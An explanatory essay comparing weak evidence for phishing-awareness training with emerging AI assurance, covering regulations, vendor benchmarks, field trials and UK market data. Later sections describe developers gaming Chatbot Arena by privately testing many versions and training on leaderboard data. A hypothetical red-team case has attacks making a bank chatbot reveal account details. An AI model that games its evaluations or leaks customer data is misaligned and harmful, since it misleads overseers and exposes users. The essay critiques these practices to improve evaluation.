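# Can the AI assurance market avoid the evidence problems of security awareness training?

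## What security training and AI assurance sell, and why organisations buy them

Security awareness training consists of courses and exercises meant to help employees resist attacks such as fraudulent email. AI assurance, a younger trade, consists of services that test, review or certify an AI system, or the company that built it, so that others can rely on the result. An organisation buys either one to reduce a risk it cannot easily observe. A hospital does not see the break-ins its training prevented, and a bank does not see the harm its chatbot would have done without testing. Buyers therefore rely on indirect evidence, much of which comes from vendors.

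Security training started about twenty years before AI assurance. Employers made training routine long before researchers ran large trials with an untrained comparison group. Those trials, including one at a medical centre in San Diego, found little benefit. AI assurance could still develop differently because the market is small, its technical standards are unfinished, and a White House accord and some of the laws that call for outside audits date only from 2026.

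### How security awareness training works

Phishing is email fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) cites a 2023 study in which IBM traced 16% of successful breaches to phishing, more than to any other source. Email filters stop some of these messages, and employers try to prepare their staff for the rest.

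The most general product is the annual course. An employee logs in to a website, watches videos about security threats and good habits, and answers quiz questions. UC San Diego Health, the medical centre that Ho and colleagues studied, uses a course from the training company KnowBe4. The centre's personnel system assigns the course to new staff when they join, and again 365 days after they last finished it.

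In simulated phishing, the employer or a contractor sends staff harmless fake scam emails and records who clicks. Each email uses a lure, a story meant to get the click, such as a change in vacation policy. The share of recipients who click is the failure rate. Many employers add embedded training, in which the link opens a lesson that explains the email was a test and shows how to spot the next one. San Diego bought this service from another vendor, Proofpoint. The lesson can be a fixed page of tips or a question-and-answer exercise, and it can be general or based on the email that fooled the employee.

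Embedded training is based on an idea from research on learning, that people learn more from making a decision themselves and getting feedback at the moment of a mistake than from a lecture. Early laboratory studies supported this idea, and Ho and colleagues describe a multi-billion-dollar industry that now sells embedded training as a service. Only the people who click see the lesson, so in any given month most of the workforce learns nothing from the exercise. The same platform also sends the test, delivers the lesson and counts the failures, so the vendor's product generates the main figure by which a customer would judge it.

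### The rules and forms that made training routine

Employers hope that training will change behaviour, but Ho and colleagues say organisations also buy it to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines. The wording of those rules determines what a buyer needs from a seller.

In US health care the duty dates from 2003, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The current text is in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. The rule binds health providers, health plans and the contractors who handle electronic patient data for them, and most had to comply by April 2005. Its main training requirement is that each organisation implement "a security awareness and training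 program for all members of its workforce". Under this requirement the rule lists four items: periodic security reminders, and procedures for dealing with malicious software, monitoring log-ins and managing passwords. All four are "addressable", which means an organisation may omit one if it documents why the item would not be reasonable in its setting and adopts an equivalent where that would be reasonable.

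The training standard sets no required level of performance. A hospital does not have to show that staff passed a test, that fewer of them clicked on phishing links, or that incidents fell. A separate clause requires a periodic evaluation, but only of how far the organisation's policies and procedures meet the rule.

Another clause of the rule requires organisations to put in place security measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities" to a reasonable level. When they decide on an addressable item, they must also consider how much it is likely to contribute to protecting patient data. The eCFR text therefore does contain a duty about results, but it applies to security as a whole, so a hospital can comply with the line on training without finding out whether its training works.

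Enforcement has centred on documents. *Train Your Workforce, so They Don’t Get Caught by a Phish!* (2017), a newsletter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, told organisations to think about how they would document their training: the dates, the types, the materials and the evidence that staff took part. "Any investigator or auditor will ask for documentation", it warned. Organisations must keep the required records for six years.

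Companies that handle payment cards work under a more detailed text, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), usually shortened to PCI DSS. Staff must receive training when they join and at least once every 12 months, through more than one method of communication. Once a year they must also acknowledge that they have read and understood the company's security policy. Beside each requirement the council prints the steps by which an assessor checks it, so there is little doubt about what counts as proof. For training, the assessor:

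- examines records to verify that staff attended on joining and every 12 months;
- examines the materials to verify that they use several methods;
- examines the yearly acknowledgments;
- interviews staff to verify that they completed the training and know their role in protecting card data.

The interview comes closest to testing whether the training works. It can show that staff clicked through the slides and remember nothing. But it tests what they can tell an assessor, not what they do with a convincing email on a busy morning. Since 31 March 2025 the training must also cover phishing and related manipulation, and the assessor verifies this by reading the course content. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests periodic phishing tests to find out how many staff report such emails, but it lists them under "good practice", so a company can pass its assessment without running one.

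Official advice also encouraged organisations to train their staff. HHS's *How to Implement Cybersecurity Workforce Training*, an undated guide for large health organisations, recommends monthly simulated phishing and calls it "the most effective means" of teaching staff to detect an attack, but gives no trial results to support this claim.

Insurers also ask companies that want cover against cyberattacks to fill in a questionnaire about their defences. In its *Cyber private enterprise Insurance application form* (2022), the British underwriter CFC asks whether the applicant simulates phishing attacks at least annually, and whether it gives yearly training on such scams to everyone involved in transferring funds. Applicants answer yes or no, and CFC does not ask how the simulations turned out. But elsewhere on the form, applicants must explain how they test the restoration of their back-ups,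 and if some of their computers lack a certain kind of monitoring software, they must give the percentage and the reason.

Other insurers have asked similar questions. Beazley (2017) asked whether the applicant trained every employee with access to its computer systems. Another Beazley form asks how often employees receive phishing training and offers three answers: never or not regularly, annually, and twice a year or more. Chubb has a single box for "Phishing simulations or training for employees", which an applicant can tick for doing either. An applicant with an excellent programme and one with a useless programme would give identical answers on these forms, although an underwriter can ask for more information before setting a price.

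The rules may have been written this way for practical reasons. The HIPAA rule covers small clinics as well as hospital chains, and few clinics could run an experiment on their own staff. Attendance is easy to record and check, and an inspector can apply the same test everywhere. But the rules also created steady demand for a product whose effect no buyer had to demonstrate, and a seller could give customers what they needed for an inspection just by supplying completion records.

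### What AI assurance firms sell

The vocabulary of AI assurance is looser. Four services recur, and they produce quite different things.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. In a typical job, a bank about to launch a customer chatbot might hire a security firm to spend two weeks trying to make the chatbot reveal account details or give illegal advice. The bank gets a list of the attacks that worked, which can't include attacks nobody thought of. Many buyers are still unfamiliar with the service. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put familiarity with red-teaming in British industry at 35%.

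An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Many of the best-known evaluations test models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked with the frontier developer Anthropic and with OpenMined to pilot secure enclaves, closed computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a system while confidential material stays protected. This arrangement differs from an ordinary sale because the provider is a public institute and, in the place of a buyer, there is a developer that grants access.

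An audit examines a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A technical audit measures a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias. A compliance audit checks whether a team or organisation has completed certain processes or met certain legal requirements. The paper cites BABL AI, which audits automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers choose among job applicants. The natural customers are the employers who use these tools and the companies that make them. New York City's Local Law 144, on bias audits of hiring software, gives some of them a legal reason to buy.

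Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, reports that it has certified the accounting and consulting firm KPMG Australia to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies and processes by which an organisation governs its use of AI. The certificate covers KPMG Australia's policies and processes, so a client who wants to know whether a particular AI tool gives sound answers would need other evidence.

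Accreditation is the approval of an auditor or certifier by a higher body. In the UK that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which in 2025 was piloting accreditation for firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. In July of that year BSI published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers, and a BSI director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it gains if buyers distrust its unaccredited competitors, though the warning may still be right.

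An examiner's independence depends on its contracts as well as on whether it is a separate company. Groves and colleagues call an examination first-party when a company assesses itself, second-party when the examiner has a contract with the company under examination, and third-party when no such contract exists, for instance because a government appointed the examiner. DSIT's roadmap uses "third-party" more broadly, for any outside firm, including those that sell tailored services to the companies they assess. By the stricter definition, much of that business is second-party. The difference matters because of an arrangement known as auditee pays, in which a company chooses and pays its own examiner. Some lawmakers have looked for a middle course, as in California's SB 813, which defines an independent verification organisation as a private body that the state recognises to assess AI systems.

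### Why companies buy AI assurance

Reputation seems to be the main reason organisations have bought AI assurance so far. In its 2024 report, DSIT found that most users sought assurance to reduce reputational risk and might not appreciate what it could do about other risks. Foreign regulation also played a part, as British customers increasingly had the EU's AI Act and the New York law in mind when they looked for a provider.

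Organisations that buy assurance for their reputation need something to show, and there are signs that an outside label increases trust. In a survey of 8,911 working professionals for BSI, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups did not always want to understand assurance in depth, and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. This is sensible for busy people, provided that somebody has checked what the mark is based on.

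The quality of AI assurance is currently hard to check. DSIT conceded in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of the goods and services on the British market was unclear. Certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. In June 2026 the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, the trade association that leads the industry group in the government's follow-up work.

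### The size and make-up of the UK market

In its roadmap of September 2025, DSIT counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. They had about 12,500 employees, and their gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on inputs) was £1.01 billion in 2024. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to wider adoption of AI came down. Ten months earlier, it had forecast £6.53 billion for the same year, assuming that growth continued at the pace of the previous five years. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on their assumptions. The roadmap also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms and does not reconcile that number with the 524. Perhaps many of the 524 have their headquarters abroad.

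The make-up of the market is more revealing than its size. These are the groups in DSIT's 2024 analysis, which the roadmap draws on:

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of the 524 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, with assurance as one line among several | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Companies that build AI are the largest group of suppliers, and specialists make up about a sixth of the total. By the government's counts, the number of specialists grew from 17 to 84 in two years. Most are small, and together they account for £360 million of the £1.01 billion.

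BSI has raised the concern that the number of AI developers among assurance providers casts doubt on independence and rigour. Participants in DSIT's focus groups felt that assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a developer with a profit motive. DSIT added that an in-house supplier may tolerate more risk than the product's users would, and so may spend too little on checking the product.

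However, a reasonable explanation for the pattern is that developers know how they built their models and where the weak points are. Outsiders often cannot get that information, because firms want to protect their commercial secrets or do not know what an assessor needs. DSIT treats this lack of access as one of four main barriers to the market for outside assurance. Better-informed examiners therefore tend to be less independent. Security training never posed this difficulty in the same form, since researchers could measure clicks without the vendor's trade secrets.

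### Four problems with the evidence

The evidence for security training has four recurring weaknesses: sellers evaluate their own products, there are no control groups, evaluations measure a proxy instead of harm, and completing the training is enough to meet the requirement. AI assurance could have a version of each. The AI examples here show where these could arise, but don't establish how common they are.

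Some companies that profit from a service also produce the figures on how well it works. KnowBe4, which sells security training, analysed 67.7 million phishing simulations in 62,460 organisations for its *Phishing By Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025). A sample that large removes most of the statistical noise, but KnowBe4 still decided what to count and how to present it. An AI developer that tests its own model and publishes the score is in a similar position, and so is an assurance firm that reports how many faults its own tool catches.

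A control group is a set of comparable people or systems that don't receive the measure being tested. Without one, nobody can tell whether the training or something else caused a change. Ho and colleagues found that some lures fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%, so an employer who sent a convincing lure in January and an obvious one in June would see the failure rate fall sharply even if no one had learned anything. Similarly, if a company pays for red-teaming, patches its chatbot and then receives fewer complaints, the patch may have helped or the users may have changed. AI testers have an advantage over trainers because they can copy a system exactly and leave one copy unpatched.

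A proxy measure is something easy to count that stands in for the outcome people care about. Employers worry about stolen data and money but count clicks on fake emails. An AI assessor may use a bias metric when the real concern is unfair treatment of job applicants. Proxies are often unavoidable because serious harm is rare and slow to come to light. They become a problem when they are poorly chosen or when nobody has checked whether they rise and fall with the harm. DSIT cites a review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or included problematic metrics that could lead to harm.

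The last weakness comes more from the rules than from the measurements. Under PCI DSS, attendance records and signed acknowledgments do much to satisfy the assessor, whether or not staff behave any differently afterwards. A compliance audit of an AI company could work the same way if the auditor confirmed that the company had completed a risk assessment but never asked whether the assessment had changed the product. This is called checkbox assurance, which records that someone carried out a procedure, whatever its effect on risk. British firms already know compliance audits well. DSIT put familiarity with them at 94%, compared with 35% for red-teaming.

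## Figures published by the companies selling the service

KnowBe4, whose annual course UC San Diego Health uses, publishes a yearly benchmark of how many employees fall for simulated phishing emails. Employers can use it to compare their staff with others in the same industry. KnowBe4 also uses it to sell training, and in the 2022 edition described its customers' average improvement as "outstanding proof for gaining buy-in" for a training programme.

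### KnowBe4's benchmark

In July 2026 KnowBe4 (2026) announced the results of 42 million phishing simulations, covering 14.8 million users at 64,000 organisations. The average failure rate, which the company calls the "Phish-prone Percentage", was 33.2% before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year.

The headline put the fall after one year at 79%, which the announcement describes as the drop from 33.2% to 4.2%. That drop is 87%, since (33.2 − 4.2) ÷ 33.2 = 0.87. Starting from the 90-day figure gives 79%, since (20.1 − 4.2) ÷ 20.1 = 0.79. KnowBe4 (2026) gives the fall as 87% on its web page for the full report, as does its blog post from the day of the announcement, *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026).

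The mistake made the product look less effective than it did in the company's own data, but it suggests that nobody checked the headline against the numbers a few lines below it. The 2025 edition also has an unexplained discrepancy. KnowBe4 reported average failure rates of 33.1%, 19.8% and 4.1% for 14.5 million users, but printed a chart with averages of 34.3%, 18.9% and 4.6% for 11.9 million users.

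These are the main results of three editions:

| Edition | Users | Before training | After 90 days | After a year | Fall over the year, as KnowBe4 states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.5 million | 32.4% | 17.6% | 5% | 85% |
| 2025 | 14.5 million | 33.1% | 19.8% | 4.1% | 86% |
| 2026 | 14.8 million | 33.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% | 79% or 87% |

The pattern barely changes across the three editions. All three compare the same points in time, so a flaw in that comparison would recur every year, although a supporter of training could call the similar results replication.

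The 2022 edition explains the method in more detail than the 2025 one. For the starting figure, KnowBe4 counted "any time" that users who had not yet completed any training failed a test. For the final figure, it counted only the last test taken by users who had completed training at least a year earlier, so the two figures may not be comparable. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of clicking on any one test, both before and after training. If she receives three tests before training, she has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of failing at least one, but only a 10% chance of failing a single test a year later. If KnowBe4 counted everyone with any early failure as phish-prone, some of the reported fall came from the counting method. The wording is ambiguous, however, and the 2025 edition describes a single initial test, which would avoid the problem.

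It is also unclear how many people the one-year figure describes. The 2026 data include fewer than three simulations per user. If each simulation is one email to one person, and everyone received at least one, no more than about a sixth of the users can have had twelve monthly tests. So if the 4.2% comes from people who were tested monthly for a full year, it describes a much smaller group than the 33.2% does, unless the company left many tests out of its count.

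### Why the failure rate can fall when nobody learns

Even if every number in the benchmark is correct, it can't show that training caused the fall, because the later test emails may have been easier to spot. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who learn nothing all year. In January the company sends them a fake email about a change in vacation policy, apparently from the personnel department, and 300 of them click, a failure rate of 30%. Everyone then takes a course. In December the company sends the same people a clumsy notice about a parcel that nobody ordered, and 50 click. The failure rate is now 5%, and the training vendor can truthfully report a fall of 83%.

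If the company had sent the parcel email first, the failure rate would have risen sixfold, and managers might have concluded that the course did harm. The gap between the two emails is realistic, given the range Ho and colleagues found in San Diego. A control group would have exposed the problem. If the company had trained only 500 employees, chosen at random, and sent everyone the parcel email in December, about 25 people in each half would have clicked.

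Accidental differences between lures cancel out across KnowBe4's 64,000 organisations, but a habit that many customers share does not. If many employers choose a tempting email for the first test, perhaps to convince their managers that there is a problem, and later use a mixture of emails that are easier to spot, the average failure rate will fall everywhere. Readers cannot check whether this happened, because the 2025 edition breaks its results down by industry and size of organisation but not by lure.

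Something other than skill appears to affect the failure rates. Among large consulting companies, the rate before training was 28.4% in the 2021 edition and 52.2% in the 2022 edition. Untrained consultants are unlikely to have become nearly twice as easy to fool in a year, so a different mix of companies or emails seems a better explanation.

Dropouts can also change the average. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers of equal size, half with a failure rate of 50% and half with a rate of 10%, so the average is 30%. If the worse half cancel, the average drops to 10%, though nobody has changed. Dropouts could also raise the average, since a company with bad results has a reason to keep paying for training. Within each company, some staff leave and others never finish the course. The final figure in the 2022 method counted only people who had completed training, who may have been more careful to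 begin with.

Staff can also learn to recognise the test. They may notice that the fake emails come from the same few web addresses or arrive in the first week of the month, and warn one another. They then click on fewer simulated emails, but this may not help them with a criminal's email that looks different.

Finally, people hear about scams outside work. KnowBe4 itself said in 2022 that news and social media were making people more aware of cyber threats. It went on to argue for more training, but its observation is also a good reason to use a control group, because untrained employees are exposed to the same news.

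### The inventors' studies at Carnegie Mellon

Some early research on embedded training included people who did not receive it. Much of this work took place at Carnegie Mellon University, where Kumaraguru's doctoral thesis, *PhishGuru* (2009), described an embedded training system of the same name.

The first laboratory study had 30 participants with little technical knowledge. Each played an invented office worker and dealt with 19 emails in his inbox. Ten people received ordinary security notices, ten saw a lesson built around an annotated phishing email, and ten saw a comic strip. Before training, nearly everyone fell for the phishing email. On the last phishing email, nine of the ten people who received notices clicked, compared with seven who saw the annotated email and three who saw the comic. The comic's result is promising, but the groups were tiny, the test came in the same sitting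 as the lesson, and the accounts at risk weren't the participants' own. In a second laboratory study, people who received embedded training still did better a week later than people who got the same kind of lesson as an ordinary email.

The researchers then ran a study at a large company in Portugal. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) reported that trained employees were significantly less likely to fall for an attack a week later. Among employees given a general lesson, 42% clicked on the first email and 17% clicked on another two days later. Among those given a lesson on targeted attacks, the figure fell from 39% to 14%. A vendor could advertise these results as cuts of about 60% and 64%.

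The study also had 111 employees who received no lesson, and 20% of them clicked on the email sent on day two. The failure rate was therefore low that day even without training, and most of the apparent improvement disappears when the trained groups are compared with the untrained one. By day seven, 17% of the untrained employees clicked, compared with 14% and 17% in the two training groups. With about a hundred people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

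Kumaraguru had another explanation, that some of the untrained staff had probably seen the lessons. Everyone worked on the same floor, and the logs recorded 95 downloads of the lessons although only 50 employees had reached them by clicking. That may well be right, but then the study had no clean comparison group and could not show how well the lessons worked. The groups also differed from the start. Men made up 77% of the control group but 27% of those who got the general lesson, a gap that random assignment would be very unlikely to produce.

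A trial on the university's own campus in late 2008, later published as *School of Phish*, was much stronger. The researchers randomly assigned 515 volunteers to get no lesson, one lesson or up to two, and sent each of them seven simulated phishing emails over 28 days. They used 21 different schedules so that equal numbers of people received each email on any given day. People therefore could not appear to improve just because the last email was easy to spot.

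On day 28, 44% of the untrained volunteers clicked, compared with 24% in the one-lesson group and 26% in the two-lesson group. The researchers also sent genuine emails from the university's security office and found no significant difference in how many people clicked on those. This matters because a course that frightened people away from every link would also reduce the failure rate, while interfering with their work.

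This is evidence that embedded training can help some people for a month, but it is a weaker guide to what an employer would get. About 2% of the 21,351 people invited joined the study, after reading an invitation that mentioned identity theft. In contrast, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months and found that voluntary embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing.

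The Carnegie Mellon group also made a game, Anti-Phishing Phil, that taught players to spot fraudulent web addresses. In an online study, 2,021 people took a test before playing and another straight afterwards, but only 674 came back a week later. Kumaraguru reported that those who returned had averaged 89.1% on the test after the game, compared with 83.8% for those who did not. The finding that players retained their knowledge therefore rests on the better-performing third.

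By then, Wombat Security Technologies was commercialising PhishGuru, according to Kumaraguru's thesis. Three Carnegie Mellon professors, Norman Sadeh, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong, had founded the company, according to the university's *Proofpoint Acquires CMU spinoff Wombat Security for $225 Million*. Cranor chaired Kumaraguru's thesis committee and Hong sat on it. Kumaraguru and several of his co-authors contributed to the technology that Wombat licensed.

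Wombat used the research in its marketing. A company announcement published by Dark Reading, *Wombat's PhishGuru Expands Anti-Phishing Training*, called its package the most effective on the market and referred readers to a white paper, "An Empirical Evaluation of PhishGuru Embedded Training". Carnegie Mellon was itself an early customer. ASIS International's *Next Generation Security Awareness* (2012) reported that Mary Ann Blair, a co-author of the campus trial, had bought Wombat's two games for the university, partly because of PhishGuru's success. Proofpoint, the vendor from which San Diego bought its embedded training, announced in March 2018 that it had completed its purchase of Wombat (Proofpoint, 2018).

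None of this shows that the researchers distorted their results. They had public funding, and the thesis includes the control figures that undercut its own conclusion about the Portuguese company. KnowBe4's benchmark gives readers no comparable figures to check. But people who stood to gain from the product designed the lessons, chose the tests and decided what counted as success. Independent replication was therefore important, and large-scale replications took years to appear.

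The wider literature is also inconclusive. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) reviewed 82 studies of who falls for phishing and what helps. In the results that could be pooled, training significantly improved people's ability to detect attacks, but 45 of the 82 studies had not reported enough data to calculate an effect size.

### What sellers can measure that others cannot

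There is a good case for taking the sellers' data seriously. KnowBe4's 2025 edition covers 19 industries, seven regions and three years of simulations, far more than a university could collect with a few hundred volunteers. Employers can learn from it that large organisations tend to start with higher failure rates than small ones. The company also follows customers for longer than the Carnegie Mellon researchers followed their participants. In 2025 KnowBe4 reported average failure rates of 3.7% after two years of training and 3.6% after three. In 2026 it argued that the largest gains come between the third and twelfth months. If so, a 28-day trial would miss most of the benefit.

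Large data sets from ordinary phishing exercises can also be useful to researchers. Siadati, Palka and colleagues, from New York University and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, analysed 115,080 test emails sent to 19,180 people in one organisation and developed ways to correct some of the biases in the data. They noted that companies had been designing their own evaluations without a framework.

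Sellers are in the best position to run a proper experiment. KnowBe4 could ask a few new customers to start a randomly chosen half of their staff on the course at once and the other half three months later. After 90 days, before the second half began, everyone would get the same fake phishing email. With 10,000 people in each half and a failure rate of around 20%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one percentage point, so the 13-point improvement that KnowBe4 reports after 90 days would be unmistakable. Some customers would refuse to leave staff untrained for that long, but the company would need only about one in every 700 of its users.

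Until someone does this, a large sample measures the fall in clicks very precisely but gives little information about its cause. *Beyond the Click*, by two researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), still described the value of phishing simulation training as a "hotly-debated topic".

### Choosing which AI scores to publish

The two markets now overlap. KnowBe4 describes its business as "securing both AI agents and humans", and its platform includes security for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Buyers of AI assurance can have the same difficulty with sellers' figures, especially because developers are the largest group of suppliers in the British market.

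A developer that publishes a safety score for its own model can choose the questions, the version of the model, the rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful and the number of attempts. Suppose a type of request draws a harmful answer once in every 50 tries. If the developer tries each request once, it would report that the model responds safely 98% of the time. But a user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Both figures are correct, and a buyer who sees only the 98% may badly underestimate the risk from a persistent user.

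The developer also decides whether to publish. If it runs ten safety tests and reports the best three, readers can't tell that the other seven exist. Security training vendors have the same freedom when they pick case studies.

An outside test does not necessarily solve this problem, as a study of Chatbot Arena showed. On this public website, people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method then turns the votes into a score for each model. The scores measure which answers people prefer, not safety, but developers care about them because they attract press coverage and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

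"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, reports that the ranking site Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

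This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true quality plus some luck, because only a limited number of people vote. For N versions with measured scores s₁, s₂, …, s_N and the same true quality, the expected value of the highest score is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

The developer publishes the maximum, and readers take it for an ordinary measurement.

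Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If these are standard 95% margins, a developer that submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 20 points above the model's true level. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a developer is entitled to release its best version. The distortion comes from advertising the same score that was used to select it. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its advantage that came from luck in the selection.

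The paper is less reliable on the size of the effect with many versions. It reports a simulated gain of roughly 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. The live experiment is better evidence, though it is small.

The researchers also found that developers can train a model to do well on the leaderboard, much as staff can learn to recognise a test. Developers can collect the questions that visitors ask their models, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A customer whose questions differ from those on the leaderboard would therefore see little of the gain.

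Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after their model seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Cohere would benefit from rules that limited Meta and Google, so its interest should be treated with the same caution as KnowBe4's. But the argument about picking the highest score does not depend on who makes it. The researchers recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on how many versions a developer may test at once.

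### Testing a system and selling the repair

A red-teaming firm that also sells protection benefits from an alarming first test, which helps sell the product, and a reassuring second test, which helps keep the customer. Because of these incentives, comparing the two results can mislead a buyer even if the firm does not cheat.

Suppose a bank hires such a firm to attack its customer chatbot. The firm writes 200 attacks that make the chatbot reveal account details. It then sells the bank a filter, a program that reads each request and blocks those that look like attacks. The firm's engineers adjust the filter until it blocks 190 of the 200, and the firm reports a success rate of 95%.

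Another team now writes 200 new attacks. Eighty of them use the same tricks as the old ones, and the filter blocks 95% of these, or 76. The other 120 use tricks the engineers had not seen, and the filter blocks 20% of these, or 24. In total it blocks 100 of the 200, or 50%. The first figure was accurate, but it described attacks the firm already knew about, and the bank needs protection from new ones. Real attackers could lower the rate further by changing their approach each time the filter blocks them.

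Repeating the old attacks is still worthwhile, because it confirms that the repair fixed the weaknesses the firm had found. Buying the test and the repair together can also make sense, since the people who found a weakness often know best how to fix it, and one contract is quicker than two. However, to estimate how well the filter will work in future, the firm should set some attacks aside before tuning begins and use them only in the final test. Having a separate team write new attacks would be even better, since attacks by the same authors tend to resemble each other.

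The final test should also include ordinary customer requests, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers included genuine emails. A filter that blocked every message would stop all 200 attacks but make the bank's chatbot unusable.

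## Field experiments on phishing training

KnowBe4's benchmark has no untrained group, and the Carnegie Mellon trials were small or relied on volunteers. Since 2014 researchers have run larger experiments on ordinary employees at work. Training made little or no difference in most of them, and in one, trained staff did worse than untrained staff.

### The San Diego trial

The most detailed of these experiments took place at UC San Diego Health between January and October 2023. Ho and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. Control group members who clicked on a fake email saw an ordinary "page not found" error. In the other four groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson from Proofpoint. Two of these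 groups got a fixed page of tips and two got a question-and-answer exercise. In each pair, one group got a general version and the other got a tailored one.

The hospital also randomly split every group into four tracks, which received the emails in different orders, so trained and untrained people saw the same mix of easy and difficult emails.

Failure rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about a suspended Outlook account to 30.8% for a notice about vacation policy. These are the results for six of the ten lures, with the four trained groups averaged:

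| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Compromised login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Trained staff did better than the control group on most of the emails, but the vacation notice, which fooled the most people, fooled both about equally. Averaged over all ten emails, the failure rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. In a test sent to 1,000 people, training would prevent about 17 clicks, and about 120 people would still click.

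Avoiding one phishing email was also a poor predictor of avoiding the next. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided seven emails fell for the last one.

### Why 9.5% and 1.7 points describe the same effect

Ho and colleagues also give the benefit of embedded training as a 9.5% reduction, which sounds much larger than 1.7 points. It comes from an odds ratio of 0.905. If p is the probability that someone clicks, the odds of clicking are:

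odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The odds ratio is the odds for trained people divided by the odds for untrained people, so a value of 1 means that training made no difference. In the control group p was 13.8%, which gives odds of 0.138 ÷ 0.862 = 0.160. Multiplying by 0.905 gives odds of 0.145 for trained people, which is a probability of 0.145 ÷ 1.145, or 12.7%. The odds have fallen by 9.5% and the probability by about 8%, but only about one person in a hundred has changed their behaviour. The 8% is a share of the minority who would have clicked without training.

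This calculation gives a fall of 1.1 points rather than 1.7 because the two published figures come from different methods. The 1.7 is a plain average across the ten lures. The odds ratio comes from a statistical model that leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet seen a lesson, and adjusts for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures. Adjusting for earlier failures may hide some of the benefit, since training could have reduced them.

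Training had a small effect, but chance is an unlikely explanation for it because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.863 to 0.950. Sending the vacation notice instead of the Outlook message raised the failure rate by 29 percentage points, about 17 times as much as training lowered it.

### The annual course

Every employee had to take KnowBe4's annual course, so the hospital had no untrained group to compare against. The researchers instead compared employees by how long ago they had finished the course. Earlier studies had found that security quiz scores rise after a course and return to their old level within about five months. If the San Diego course worked the same way, people who had just taken it should have clicked less often than people who had taken it ten months before.

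Staff who had taken the course more recently did not fail less often. For every extra 30 days since the course, the odds of failing were multiplied by 0.998, a slight decrease that was not statistically significant. This comparison would miss a permanent benefit, but claiming one would weaken the case for making staff repeat the course every year.

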